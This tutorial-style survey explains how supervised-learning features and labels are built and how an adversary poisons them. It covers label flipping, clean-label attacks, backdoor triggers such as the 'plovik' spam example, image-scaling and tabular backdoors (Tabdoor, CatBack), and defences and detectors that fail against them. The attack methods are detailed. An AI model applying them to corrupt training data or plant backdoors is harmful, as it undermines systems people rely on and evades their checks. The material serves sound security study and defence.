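# How features and labels are made for supervised learning, and how an adversary can corrupt them

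## What supervised learning trains on, and what an adversary can change

Supervised learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. Each example is a pair (x, y). The input x is a list of features, which are measured or computed properties in the form the model receives, and the label y is the answer. The task is called classification when the labels are categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, and regression when they are numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature. Once trained, the model predicts a label for each new input.

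Most organisations gather at least some of their training pairs from users, websites, contractors and other software, and some of the people behind these sources may want the model to be wrong. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change the trained model. It happens before or during training, whereas in evasion an attacker crafts an input to fool a finished model.

### A small spam filter

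A spam filter might have a vocabulary of four words: free, prize, meeting, and invoice. For the message "Free prize! Claim your free gift.", software counts how often each word appears and produces x = (2, 1, 0, 0). The recipient clicks "report spam", so the provider records y = +1. A legitimate message would get y = −1.

A linear model gives each word a weight, multiplies each weight by the word's count, and adds the results to a fixed offset. If the weights are (0.8, 1.1, −0.9, −0.4) and the offset is −1, the message scores 2 × 0.8 + 1.1 − 1 = 1.7. The score is positive, so the model predicts spam.

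Training searches for weights whose predictions agree with the labels, and it measures disagreement with a number called the loss. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines a model's empirical risk as the average of this loss over the examples at hand, and much of learning theory studies the learner that picks the model with the lowest empirical risk. In practice, most learners minimise a different loss that is easier to work with. A common one for linear models is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score). For the message above, it is max(0, 1 − 1.7) = 0, so the message does not change the weights.

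Changing the label to −1 while leaving the message alone is called a label flip. It raises the loss to 1 + 1.7 = 2.7. The next training step then subtracts a small multiple of x from the weights, so the weight on "free" falls twice as much as the weight on "prize". One flip among thousands of messages has very little effect, but wrong labels change a model only through updates like this one.

To measure how well the filter handles new mail, the provider keeps a held-out test set of labelled pairs that are not used in training, and counts the filter's mistakes on it. Research filters work the same way but use more words as features. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the Enron spam dataset with 4,137 training messages, 1,035 test messages and 5,116 word-frequency features. A linear model trained on the clean data misclassifies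 about 3% of the test messages.

### Who can write to the pipeline

Between the arriving mail and the trained weights lie seven steps. Each has its own set of people who can influence what comes out.

| Step | In the spam filter | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | The provider stores incoming mail | Anyone who can send a message; for other datasets, uploaders, website owners, the people whom the data describe, data vendors |
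| Extract | Software strips formatting and splits the text into words | The sender, through the content; suppliers of the parsing code |
| Encode | Software turns words into counts or other numbers | The sender; anyone whose data helped to set the vocabulary or the scale |
| Select | The provider keeps the words that best separate spam from other mail | Anyone whose messages or labels enter that comparison |
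| Label | A user reports the message, or leaves it alone | Account holders; elsewhere, crowd workers, annotation firms, virus scanners and other models |
| Combine labels | Software merges conflicting reports into one label | Anyone who controls enough of the reporting accounts |
| Train | The provider fits the weights | Suppliers of training code or pretrained models |

Insiders with access to the database can write to every row. For outsiders, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between passive and active manipulation. A passive attacker leaves corrupted material on the web and waits for a scraper to collect it. An active attacker sends samples directly to whoever is building the dataset, as spammers do. Koh and colleagues note that an attack may take no more than opening a user account.

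The labels in this example are especially suspect because no annotator assigns them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that a spam filter's labels often come implicitly from what users do with their mail. If a user ignores a scam email, it is labeled as legitimate in the training set.

Around 2016, several large campaigns sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam classifier, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. Few real-world cases are documented because, according to the taxonomy, poisoning requires some control over training, which is hard to get. In the cases it lists, the operators kept updating their systems on newly received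 data, so attackers could study a released system and then send data to corrupt its next version.

### The threat model

A result such as "this filter survives poisoning" means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much of it they can change. The NIST taxonomy covers the first three as goals, knowledge and capabilities. The amount they can change is the attacker's budget.

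The goals follow the security property that breaks. In an availability attack the attacker wants the model to be bad in general, so that people stop using it or stop trusting it. Much of the research literature calls this untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning. In an integrity attack the model keeps working for nearly everyone and errs where the attacker wants it to. (NIST's remaining goal, privacy compromise, concerns what a model leaks about its data or itself.)

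Integrity attacks by data poisoning come in two main forms, targeted poisoning and backdoors. Targeted poisoning aims at one input or a handful. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes the aim as changing the prediction on one test sample from its true class to a class the attacker chooses, while leaving all other predictions intact. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. To plant one in the spam filter, an attacker could get a nonsense word, say "plovik", into a few dozen training messages labelled "legitimate". Because the word occurs nowhere else, the filter gives it a strongly negative weight, and a scam with enough repetitions of "plovik" in the footer then gets through.

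*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on images in which the attacker picks a share ρ of the training pairs and replaces each (x, y) with (x̃, t), where x̃ is the input with the trigger added and t is the target class. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The attacker must also get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. This takes a spammer no extra effort, since they write the input anyway, but it would be much harder for someone attacking a classifier of hospital scans.

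Attacks are usually classed by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model architecture and the settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing more than an ordinary user can observe. Grey-box covers everything between. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), for example, the attacker knows what family of models the victim will choose from but not the loss or the weights. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see even the test set, because a defence that holds against such an attacker will also hold against weaker ones. They do not claim that real attackers know this much. White-box results are therefore best read as estimates of the worst case, and treating them as forecasts overestimates the danger. Some attacks need almost no knowledge, though. Plain label flipping works in the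 black-box setting, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it may take a large share of the data to ruin a model in general.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) lists three kinds of access an attacker may have to the training data: changing labels only, features only, or both. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers the first two with one definition that sets separate limits on how far features and labels may move. If the feature limit is zero, only label flips are possible, and if the label limit is zero, the result is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters or chooses the inputs and every label looks correct to an honest annotator. Attacks that put wrong labels into the data are called dirty-label poisoning.

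Clean-label poisoning can corrupt a spam filter even though every label is correct. Suppose "invoice" appears in 40 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 1,000 spam messages. Because the word is four times as common in legitimate mail, a filter that compares these frequencies will treat it as evidence that a message is legitimate. A spammer then sends 30 more scams containing "invoice", and the recipients correctly report them all as spam. The word now appears in 40 of 1,030 spam messages, or 3.9%, compared with 4.0% of legitimate ones, so it no longer helps the filter tell them apart. If the spammer does the same with a few thousand ordinary words, legitimate mail starts landing in the spam folder. Goldblum and colleagues recount that Nelson and colleagues published essentially this attack in 2008 against SpamBayes, a filter that compares word frequencies. An auditor who rechecked every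 label would find no mistake, which is why *SAGE* (2026) calls clean-label attacks the stealthier kind.

NIST defines a clean-label attack slightly differently, as one in which the attacker has no control over the labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but they differ when an attacker who could change the labels leaves them correct.

An attacker's budget is the number or share of training examples they can add or alter. Papers compute the share in two ways. Suya and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, while *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* divides by the size of the whole training set after poisoning. The two results are close when the budget is small. Adding 124 poisoned messages to Enron's 4,137 gives 3.0% by the first method and 2.9% by the second. Papers disagree more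 about which budgets are realistic. Experiments commonly use 1% to 3%, and Koh and colleagues stay at or below 3% because real attackers may control only a small fraction of the data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* argues that this is too low when the data come from sensors, because a plant may buy all its devices from one or two suppliers, and an attacker could then use the same flaw to compromise many of them with little extra effort.

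With these parts in place, an attack is a short game. Suya and colleagues write the untargeted version as follows:

1. Someone draws a clean training set D from the true distribution of data.
2. The attacker adds a poisoned set P, with at most ε × |D| examples, all of them from a permitted set C.
3. The victim trains on D and P together by minimising the loss.

The attacker wants the resulting model to have the highest possible error on fresh, clean data. The set C rules out impossible inputs, such as a word count of −2, and can also exclude inputs that a known defence would remove. The attacker's problem is hard because judging a candidate P in the second step requires working out what model the victim would train on it in the third.

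### Random mistakes and placed mistakes

Training data contain wrong labels even without an adversary, because people misread messages, click the wrong button and disagree about what spam is. Diochnos distinguishes this kind of noise from poisoning, in which an adversary has a budget fixed in advance and chooses which examples to corrupt. Under noise, there is no such budget, and chance determines which examples can be corrupted.

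The harm done by wrong labels depends heavily on which examples they fall on. Suppose 1,000 training messages contain 30 wrong labels, or 3%, and 40 of the messages are scams that promise a refund. If the wrong labels fall at random, one or two will land on refund scams, and the other 38 or 39 scams will be labeled correctly. If an attacker puts all 30 on refund scams, three quarters of those scams are mislabeled, and the filter may well learn that "refund" marks honest mail. Overall accuracy would show little of this damage, because refund scams are only 4% of the mail. Even if the filter let every one through, its error on a typical test set would rise by at most four percentage points.

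Experiments also show that it matters which labels an attacker flips. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a malware study by Li and colleagues that used clustering to find the most influential samples. In that study, flipping a small, well-chosen subset of labels could do far more damage than random flipping. An attacker who can also write the inputs has more options. On the Enron dataset, Koh and colleagues raised the test error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned messages, even though the defender had first run automatic filters to remove suspicious examples. They chose the word counts as well as the labels, so we can't attribute the 21-point increase to label placement alone.

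The damage poisoning does on one dataset is a poor guide to the damage on another, even with the same budget and the same kind of model. Suya and colleagues ran the best available attacks at a 3% budget against undefended linear models on several standard datasets. Error rose by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron spam dataset, but by less than 4 on two tasks of telling handwritten digits apart (1 from 7, and 6 from 9). Their explanation is that a task resists poisoning when its classes lie far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poison points is small. They prove this for idealised data and find that it largely holds on the real datasets. Digit images fit the description fairly well, and their pixel values are confined to a fixed range. In spam, word counts can go very high, and a spammer can write almost anything.

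### Two measures of an attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, untampered test data. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; some papers call it poison test accuracy. Invented counts for the "plovik" backdoor illustrate both measures.

The test set has 600 legitimate messages and 400 spam messages. The poisoned filter correctly classifies 582 of the legitimate messages and 388 of the spam messages, so its clean accuracy is 970 / 1,000 = 97.0%. The experimenter then adds the trigger to the 400 spam messages and runs them again. Now 368 pass as legitimate, for an attack success rate of 368 / 400 = 92%. This should be compared with the 3% (12 of 400) that passed without the trigger. The 600 legitimate messages are excluded because the label the attacker wants is already correct for them. Including them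 would raise the rate to about 97% and overstate the attack's success.

An availability attack's success is measured by how much it lowers clean accuracy, so it is comparatively easy to notice. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring standard performance metrics will usually reveal such attacks. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, and a provider who does not know the trigger cannot directly compute the attack success rate. Even clean accuracy is reliable only if the attacker could not reach the test set. If the provider draws its test messages from the same stream of user reports as its training messages, some of the flipped labels will end up in the test set too, and a filter that has learned to pass refund scams will be scored as correct when it passes them.

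## How raw records become encoded features

An email arrives with headers, formatting codes and perhaps an attachment, and software converts it in stages into the (2, 1, 0, 0) that the spam filter's model receives. The software extracts the usable content from the file, cleans up bad or missing values, and encodes what is left as numbers. An attacker who writes some of the records can exploit these stages so that a harmless-looking record reaches the model as something else. Some stages also compute their settings from the training data, so the attacker's records can change the numbers that encode other people's records.

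### From file to content

After stripping an email's formatting and splitting its text into words (tokenising), many pipelines convert everything to lower case, cut words down to their stems so that "prizes" counts as "prize", and drop very common words such as "the".

The recipient never sees the output of these steps, so a spammer can change what the software reads without changing what the recipient sees. White text on a white background adds words that the software counts but the reader can't see. If the spammer replaces an "e" in "free" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, the reader still sees "free", but the software finds a word that isn't in its vocabulary. This matters in training data because the label describes what the recipient saw. If a newsletter hides "plovik" in white text and its readers leave it in their inboxes, the filter trains on a message labeled "legitimate"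 that contains a word those readers never saw.

An image-recognition network usually accepts only one size of picture. VGG19, a widely used network from 2014, takes 224 × 224 pixels. Most photos are larger, so software shrinks them first. Xiao and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) that an attacker can alter a photo so that it looks unchanged at full size but turns into a different picture when the software shrinks it. The attack also worked on commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, which did not disclose how they scaled images.

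*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traces the weakness in image scaling to pixels that the software skips. Shrinking an 896 × 896 photo to 224 × 224 turns each 4 × 4 block into one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other fifteen. An attacker who rewrites only the copied pixels controls the entire small image while changing 6.25% of the pixels in the large one.

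Other methods blend several pixels within a small window, the kernel. If β is the ratio of the old width to the new one and σ is the kernel's width in pixels, at most σ²/β² of the pixels in a square photo affect the result. In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, bilinear scaling had a fixed σ of 2. At most a quarter of the pixels therefore affect the result at β = 4, and a sixteenth at β = 8, so an attacker can make the attack easier by submitting a larger photo. In a user study, the 36 participants missed most attacks on these two libraries when β exceeded 5.

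To build such an image, the attacker starts with the photo that people should see, S, and the small picture that the model should receive, T. They look for the smallest change Δ, measured in squared pixel differences, for which scale(S + Δ) matches T to within a small tolerance at every pixel. Standard solvers can handle this problem. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but nothing about the model.

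In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used the technique to hide poison from people who inspect training images. They enlarged the small photos in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels so that the images could then be shrunk. Their backdoor trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner. When they poisoned 5% of the training images, the trigger worked almost every time, and it worked equally well when the square appeared only after shrinking. A close look at the corner still revealed unusual noise. The attack also changed the labels, so an auditor could still have found mislabelled images, such as a truck labelled as a bird.

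Their second attack kept the labels correct. To make the network misclassify one chosen photo, for example a dog as a cat, they blended the dog into cat photos at 30% opacity. Normally this leaves a faint dog visible in each picture. With the scaling trick, the full-size photo showed only the cat, even on close inspection, because the change was weak and spread across the whole image. Across 50 pairs of classes, hiding the poison reduced the success rate only slightly.

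The repair is to use a scaling method that takes every pixel into account. Area scaling averages all the pixels in a block with equal weight, so an attacker must rewrite much of the photo to control the result. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically against area scaling that always produced the target picture after shrinking, but they overwrote so much of the large photo that parts of the target were visible in every one. The Pillow library also resists the attack, except in nearest-neighbour mode, because it widens the kernel as the photo gets larger. For pipelines that must keep a vulnerable method, Quiring and colleagues proposed replacing each pixel that the method would sample with the median of its neighbours. This restored the network's original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked images.

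*Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting the attack, says that both repairs are incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and can degrade the image. Neither criticism applies strongly to the median filter, which runs before any scaling method and preserved the prediction for about 99% of untouched images. A faster version that picks a random neighbouring pixel did so for only 89% to 98%. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends the attack to the raw sensor data from which a camera produces a picture, and concludes that average and median filters are not necessarily reliable there, because a defence must also preserve the picture's content.

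Area scaling stops an attack without revealing that there was one. A provider who wants to know whether someone tampered with a dataset also needs a detector. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) developed two kinds in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. The first examines the image's frequency spectrum, where pixels altered at regular intervals produce peaks in predictable places. The second examines the pixels directly. Both caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attack changed only a small area, as a backdoor trigger does, the frequency method caught 90% and the pixel method at least three quarters. An attacker who knew about the detectors could defeat the frequency method but not the pixel method, so the paper recommends running both.

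It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Rieck, who worked on all three studies, said in a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that nobody had reported a case.

### Fixed and fitted transforms

After extraction, the table may have gaps. A common way to fill them in a numerical column is mean imputation, which replaces each gap with the average of the known values. Suppose 99 customers state their income, with an average of 50 (in thousands), and other customers leave the field blank. One fake customer who enters 5,050 raises the average to 100, so every blank is filled with 100.

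Mean imputation is a fitted transform, a preprocessing step whose parameters come from the training data. Fixed transforms, such as converting text to lower case or dividing pixel values by 255, have no such parameters, so a record's features don't depend on the rest of the dataset. With a fitted transform, they depend partly on other records, including any that an attacker has submitted. An attacker can therefore change far more training inputs than the ones they tamper with directly.

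Most of the usual encodings are fitted in some respect.

| Encoding | What it does | What it takes from the training data | What added records can do to honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | Maps a column onto the range 0 to 1 | Minimum and maximum | One extreme value squeezes all the others together |
| One-hot | Gives each category its own column of zeros and ones | List of categories | Very little, unless the pipeline limits the number of columns |
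| Ordinal | Numbers the categories 0, 1, 2 and so on | List of categories and their order | A new category that sorts first raises every other number by one |
| Frequency | Replaces a category with its count or share | Counts | Extra records change the category's number |
| Target (mean) | Replaces a category with its average label | Counts and labels | Extra records or wrong labels change the category's number |
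| Hashing | Assigns each word to a column by a fixed formula | Nothing | Nothing, though an added word may share a column with an honest one |
| TF-IDF | Multiplies a word's count by a weight for rarity | Number of messages containing each word | Extra messages with the word lower its weight everywhere |

Min–max scaling computes (x − min) / (max − min). If the values in a column run from 20 to 120, then 70 becomes 50 / 100 = 0.5. If an attacker injects one record with a value of 1,020, the range grows to 1,000 and 70 becomes 0.05. The original values, which spanned 0 to 1, now lie between 0 and 0.1.

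How much harm this does depends on the model. Decision trees split a column at thresholds and use only the order of its values, so they are practically unaffected. A linear model could compensate with a weight ten times as large, but many training methods penalise large weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the label of the most similar training records, is affected most. One absurd payment has shrunk differences in the amount column tenfold, so a fraud detector of this kind compares payments almost entirely on the other columns.

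The median and the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the data, are much harder to move. Suppose the column contains each whole number from 20 to 120 once. The median is 70, the quartiles are 45 and 95, and the formula (x − median) / IQR turns 70 into 0 and 120 into 1. Adding the record of 1,020 moves the median to 70.5 and the IQR to 50.5, so 70 becomes −0.01 and 120 becomes 0.98. The attacker would need 34 such records, a quarter of the resulting dataset, to move the upper quartile past the honest values. However, the fake record itself is encoded as 18.8, which can still distort a model that is sensitive to outliers.

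A cleaning rule might remove the outlier first, but many cleaning rules are also fitted to the data. A common one drops any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the same column, this rule removes up to eleven records with a value of 1,020. Twelve such records inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule keeps them all. The provider can avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance, based on what the column measures.

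TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) creates the same dependence in text. A common version of its rarity weight is ln(N / d), where N is the number of messages and d is the number that contain the word. If "invoice" appears in 10 of 1,000 messages, its weight is ln(1,000 / 10) ≈ 4.6. Adding 90 messages that contain the word lowers the weight to ln(1,090 / 100) ≈ 2.4, which reduces the feature by almost half in every legitimate invoice.

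Hashing avoids this, because the formula that assigns a word to a column ignores the training data. But there are usually more possible words than columns, so some words share a column. An attacker who knows the formula can search for a nonsense word that is assigned to the same column as "invoice" and fill scam messages with it. The features of honest invoices don't change, but training then gives the shared column a weight that counts towards spam. Adding a secret key to the formula makes such a word much harder to find.

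### When labels become features

With target encoding, corrupted labels as well as corrupted inputs can change the features of honest records. Data scientists use it for columns with thousands of categories, such as the merchant in a table of card payments, because one-hot encoding would add a column for each category. Each merchant's code is the average label of its payments, counting fraud as 1 and honest payments as 0. If 1 of a merchant's 10 payments was fraudulent, the code is 0.10. If an adversary injects ten more payments labeled "fraud", the code rises to 11 / 20 = 0.55 for every payment to that merchant, including the honest ones.

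Smoothing reduces the effect by treating each merchant as if it had m extra payments with a typical fraud rate, called the prior. The code becomes (frauds + m × prior) / (payments + m). With a prior of 0.10 and m = 20, the clean code is still (1 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 0.10, but the poisoned code is (11 + 2) / (20 + 20) = 0.325. The increase is half what it was without smoothing. A larger m would reduce the increase further, but would also shrink real differences between merchants with few payments.

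Target encoding computes features from labels, so an attacker who can change only labels can also alter the inputs. Without smoothing, flipping four of this merchant's nine honest labels raises its code from 0.10 to 0.50, which changes the encoded input for all ten payments. Well-designed pipelines compute each record's code from other records' labels, so that the record's own label doesn't leak into its input. This gives little protection against poisoning, because the other records' labels still include the wrong ones.

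### Triggers in tables

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the features of anyone else's records, but the trigger must still be present after encoding. In a table, a trigger is a value or combination of values in certain columns. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested simple triggers in an attack known as Tabdoor. They changed one to three numerical columns in some training rows and relabelled those rows as the target class. The attacker in their tests could read the training data but did not know the model.

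The first version of the trigger used values above the column's maximum by 10% of its range. With a trigger in just one column, even the least effective one, poisoning 3% of the training rows brought the attack success rate close to 100% in all but one case across four standard datasets and three neural networks designed for tables. In most experiments, this type of trigger also exceeded 90% success when the attacker poisoned only rows that already belonged to the target class and left their labels unchanged. But a check for out-of-range values would find it easily. If min–max scaling maps the column's honest minimum to 0, the trigger would also divide every honest scaled value in the column by 1.1.

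The second version kept its values within the range. It set the three most important columns to their most common values, and Pleiter and colleagues verified that no clean row had all three together. Each value is common alone, so checking columns one at a time would not reveal the attack. This version needed a higher poisoning rate, up to 3%, to bring the attack's success rate close to 100% in most cases.

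Tabdoor left categorical columns alone, largely because of one-hot encoding, which turns green into (0, 1, 0) in a column whose possible values are red, green and blue. In an image, an attacker can refine a trigger by following the gradient, which means changing every pixel slightly in whichever direction most increases the model's confidence in the target class. Changing green slightly to (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) gives a vector that matches no colour, and (1, 1, 0) would mean two colours at once, which a simple validity check would reject.

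Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, got around this by replacing each category with a single number based on how often it occurs. If c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category in the column, the number is

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

The most common category gets 0, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. Four categories with counts of 5, 3, 3 and 1 therefore get 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two middle categories have the same number, so the table could not be converted back. CatBack breaks the tie with a step one decimal place smaller than the first non-zero decimal place of the smallest gap between different numbers. The gap here is 0.5, so the step is 0.01. CatBack adds this step to the tied categories in alphabetical order, which gives final numbers of 0, 0.50, 0.51 and 1. A lookup table links each number to its category.

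With every column in this form, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a model of their own on the converted table.
2. From the rows outside the target class, they select the share μ to which this model gives the highest target-class confidence. Setting μ = 1 selects them all.
3. Using gradient descent, they find one list of changes, δ, with a number for each column, that pushes the selected rows into the target class. They clip each result to the column's observed range and round categorical numbers to the nearest valid one.
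4. They add δ to randomly chosen rows, change those rows' labels to the target class, and convert the table back to its original categories.

The victim receives an ordinary-looking table and can encode it in the usual way. The experiments used an ordinal encoder. The attacker uses a universal perturbation δ, adding the same changes to every row. Because the rows start with different values, they also end up with different values, so a defender has no fixed combination to search for.

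The third step minimises the average of

−log f_t(x̂) + β‖x̂ − mode‖₁ + λ‖x̂ − mode‖₂²,

where x̂ is the triggered row, f_t is the model's confidence in the target class, and "mode" is a row made up of each column's most common value. Tajalli and colleagues set both β and λ to 0.1. They explain the last two terms as a way to alter few columns and avoid large changes. As written, however, these terms measure how far the triggered row is from a typical row, and a row that was unusual to begin with could need many changes to get closer.

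This attacker has full access to the training set and changes labels as well as features. Someone who publishes a dataset or prepares one for a client might be in that position, but a bank customer who can add a few rows would not. Tajalli and colleagues also tested an attacker with only 10% of the data. The success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest datasets, but was 88% to 95% on census data and 52% to 83% on bank marketing data, the smallest set.

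The five datasets cover census incomes, bank marketing, forest cover types, card fraud and particle physics. Three of the four models, FT-Transformer, SAINT and TabNet, are neural networks. The fourth, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. XGBoost doesn't provide the gradients that the attack needs, so the attacker optimised the trigger on TabNet and used the same trigger against XGBoost. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% in most cases, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

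For comparison, Tajalli and colleagues ran the in-range version of Tabdoor and a version of BadNets adapted to tables, which uses random valid values as its trigger. On three datasets all the methods scored above 93%, so the differences show up mainly on the other two. These are the attack success rates there, in percent, with 2% of the rows poisoned:

| Dataset | Attack | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
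|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Tabdoor | 15.2 | 17.5 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Census income | BadNets | 86.8 | 87.8 | 53.0 | 100.0 |
| Census income | CatBack | 99.6 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Bank marketing | Tabdoor | 28.8 | 78.1 | 24.2 | 99.3 |
| Bank marketing | BadNets | 96.0 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 99.7 |
| Bank marketing | CatBack | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 97.3 |

CatBack clearly outperforms Tabdoor on the census data, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the new encoding, because CatBack can alter every column while Tabdoor alters three. The card fraud and particle physics datasets have no categorical columns. The forest dataset has 44, but in the standard version these are already one-hot columns for wilderness area and soil type. CatBack treats each as a separate feature, so a trigger could give one patch of forest two soil types. The evidence for the categorical conversion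 therefore comes mostly from the two smallest datasets.

The attack also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning platform, whose AutoML service automatically cleans a table and trains a model on it. With 2% of the rows poisoned, its success rate ranged from 97% on the bank data to 100% on three of the other datasets. The platform gave no warning about the data or the backdoor.

Tajalli and colleagues then tried several defences. Spectral Signatures removes the training rows whose activations inside a trained network stand out most along the activations' main direction of variation. It had separated most of Tabdoor's poisoned rows from the clean ones until Pleiter and colleagues switched to values that were common within the target class. Against CatBack, it failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the defender knew the budget, and it succeeded mostly on the bank data.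 Neural Cleanse and Beatrix detected nothing. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that a suspiciously small trigger can reach, and Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between activations.

General outlier detectors did no better. On the forest data, Isolation Forest flagged 9,296 rows, the same number the attacker had poisoned, but none of the flagged rows were poisoned. On the census data, DBSCAN found 94 of the 520 poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 unpoisoned ones.

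Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean data and then trains the remaining network further. Its results in *CatBack* are mixed, although the abstract lists it among the defences that failed. In FT-Transformer it cut the attack success rate to 0.15% on card fraud and to about 25% on the census and bank data, but the backdoor survived on the two largest datasets. In SAINT the rate never fell below 65%. Retraining on data with a shifted distribution also gave mixed results. On the census data, the success rate fell to 19% in TabNet but stayed at 99% in SAINT, so scheduled retraining, which Tajalli and colleagues suggest as a possible mitigation, would protect only some models.

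## How features are selected or learned, and how that choice is corrupted

Encoding often produces more columns than a model needs. In feature selection, the spam filter keeps only its most useful words. This reduces the computation needed for training, makes the model easier to interpret, and can improve accuracy when examples are scarce. For images and free text, a neural network usually learns the features instead. Both processes depend on training data, so an attacker who can alter that data can influence which properties of an input the model uses.

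### Filter, wrapper and embedded selection

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2015) sorts feature selection methods by how they involve the classifier. A filter method scores features mostly without regard to the classifier's accuracy, for example by how much information each one carries about the label. A wrapper method retrains the classifier on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that works best. An embedded method selects features during training.

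The best-known embedded method is LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator). It fits a linear model f(x) = w·x + b by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first part is the average squared error on the n training examples. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, with strength λ. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and LASSO drops the features with those weights.

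The rule for dropping a feature is simple if all the features are uncorrelated with one another and everything, including the label, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let c be a feature's correlation with the label. Moving its weight away from zero reduces the error at a rate of |c| at first, and the rate falls as the weight grows. The penalty costs λ per unit throughout. The weight therefore grows until the two rates match:

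w = sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0).

When λ = 0.25, a feature with a correlation of 0.30 gets a weight of 0.05. If poisoning lowers the correlation to 0.24, the weight becomes zero and the feature is dropped.

An attacker can get a feature dropped by flipping only a few labels. Suppose half of 1,000 messages are spam, half contain a certain word, and we code both properties as +1 or −1. If word and label agree in 650 messages and disagree in 350, their correlation is (650 − 350) / 1,000 = 0.30. An attacker who flips 30 of the agreeing labels, 15 in each direction, changes the counts to 620 and 380 and the correlation to 0.24. If the cutoff for keeping a feature lies between those two values, flipping 3% of the labels removes the word from all 1,000 training inputs and from every message the filter later classifies.

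### Adding, removing and flipping features

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) lists three goals for an attack on feature selection: adding a feature that does not belong in the true model, removing one that does, or making either change. Each goal also has a targeted version, in which the attacker chooses the feature in advance.

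A spammer might want to remove the words their messages use most from the selected features, and add words they can easily change later, so that future spam gets past the filter. Deng and colleagues give an example outside security, in which a drug company makes an irrelevant factor appear to contribute to a disease to advertise a medicine. The company's aim is to change the list of selected features, so the attack can succeed even if the model's predictions stay accurate.

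### An attack on PDF malware detection

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested attacks with the broader aim of making the selected features and the resulting classifier as bad as possible. They attacked LASSO and two related methods: ridge regression, which penalises squared weights instead of absolute ones, and the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties.

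Their attacker adds files to the training set and chooses each file's features x_c to maximise

W = (1/m) Σⱼ ½(f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)² + λΩ(w),

where Ω is the victim's penalty and the m pairs (x̂ⱼ, ŷⱼ) are clean examples in the attacker's possession. The victim learns f and w from the clean and poisoned files together, but W counts errors only on the clean ones, because the poisoned files will not appear in the test data. Every change to x_c therefore changes the model inside the formula.

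Xiao and colleagues avoided trying every possible file by working out how the trained weights shift when x_c moves slightly. The slopes of the training objective are zero at the victim's optimum, and requiring them to stay zero as x_c moves gives a system of linear equations for the shift in the weights. The attacker then moves the poisoned file a step in the direction that raises W, pulls it back within the permitted range if necessary, retrains, and repeats. If there are several poisoned files, the attacker adjusts them one at a time and cycles through them until W stops rising.

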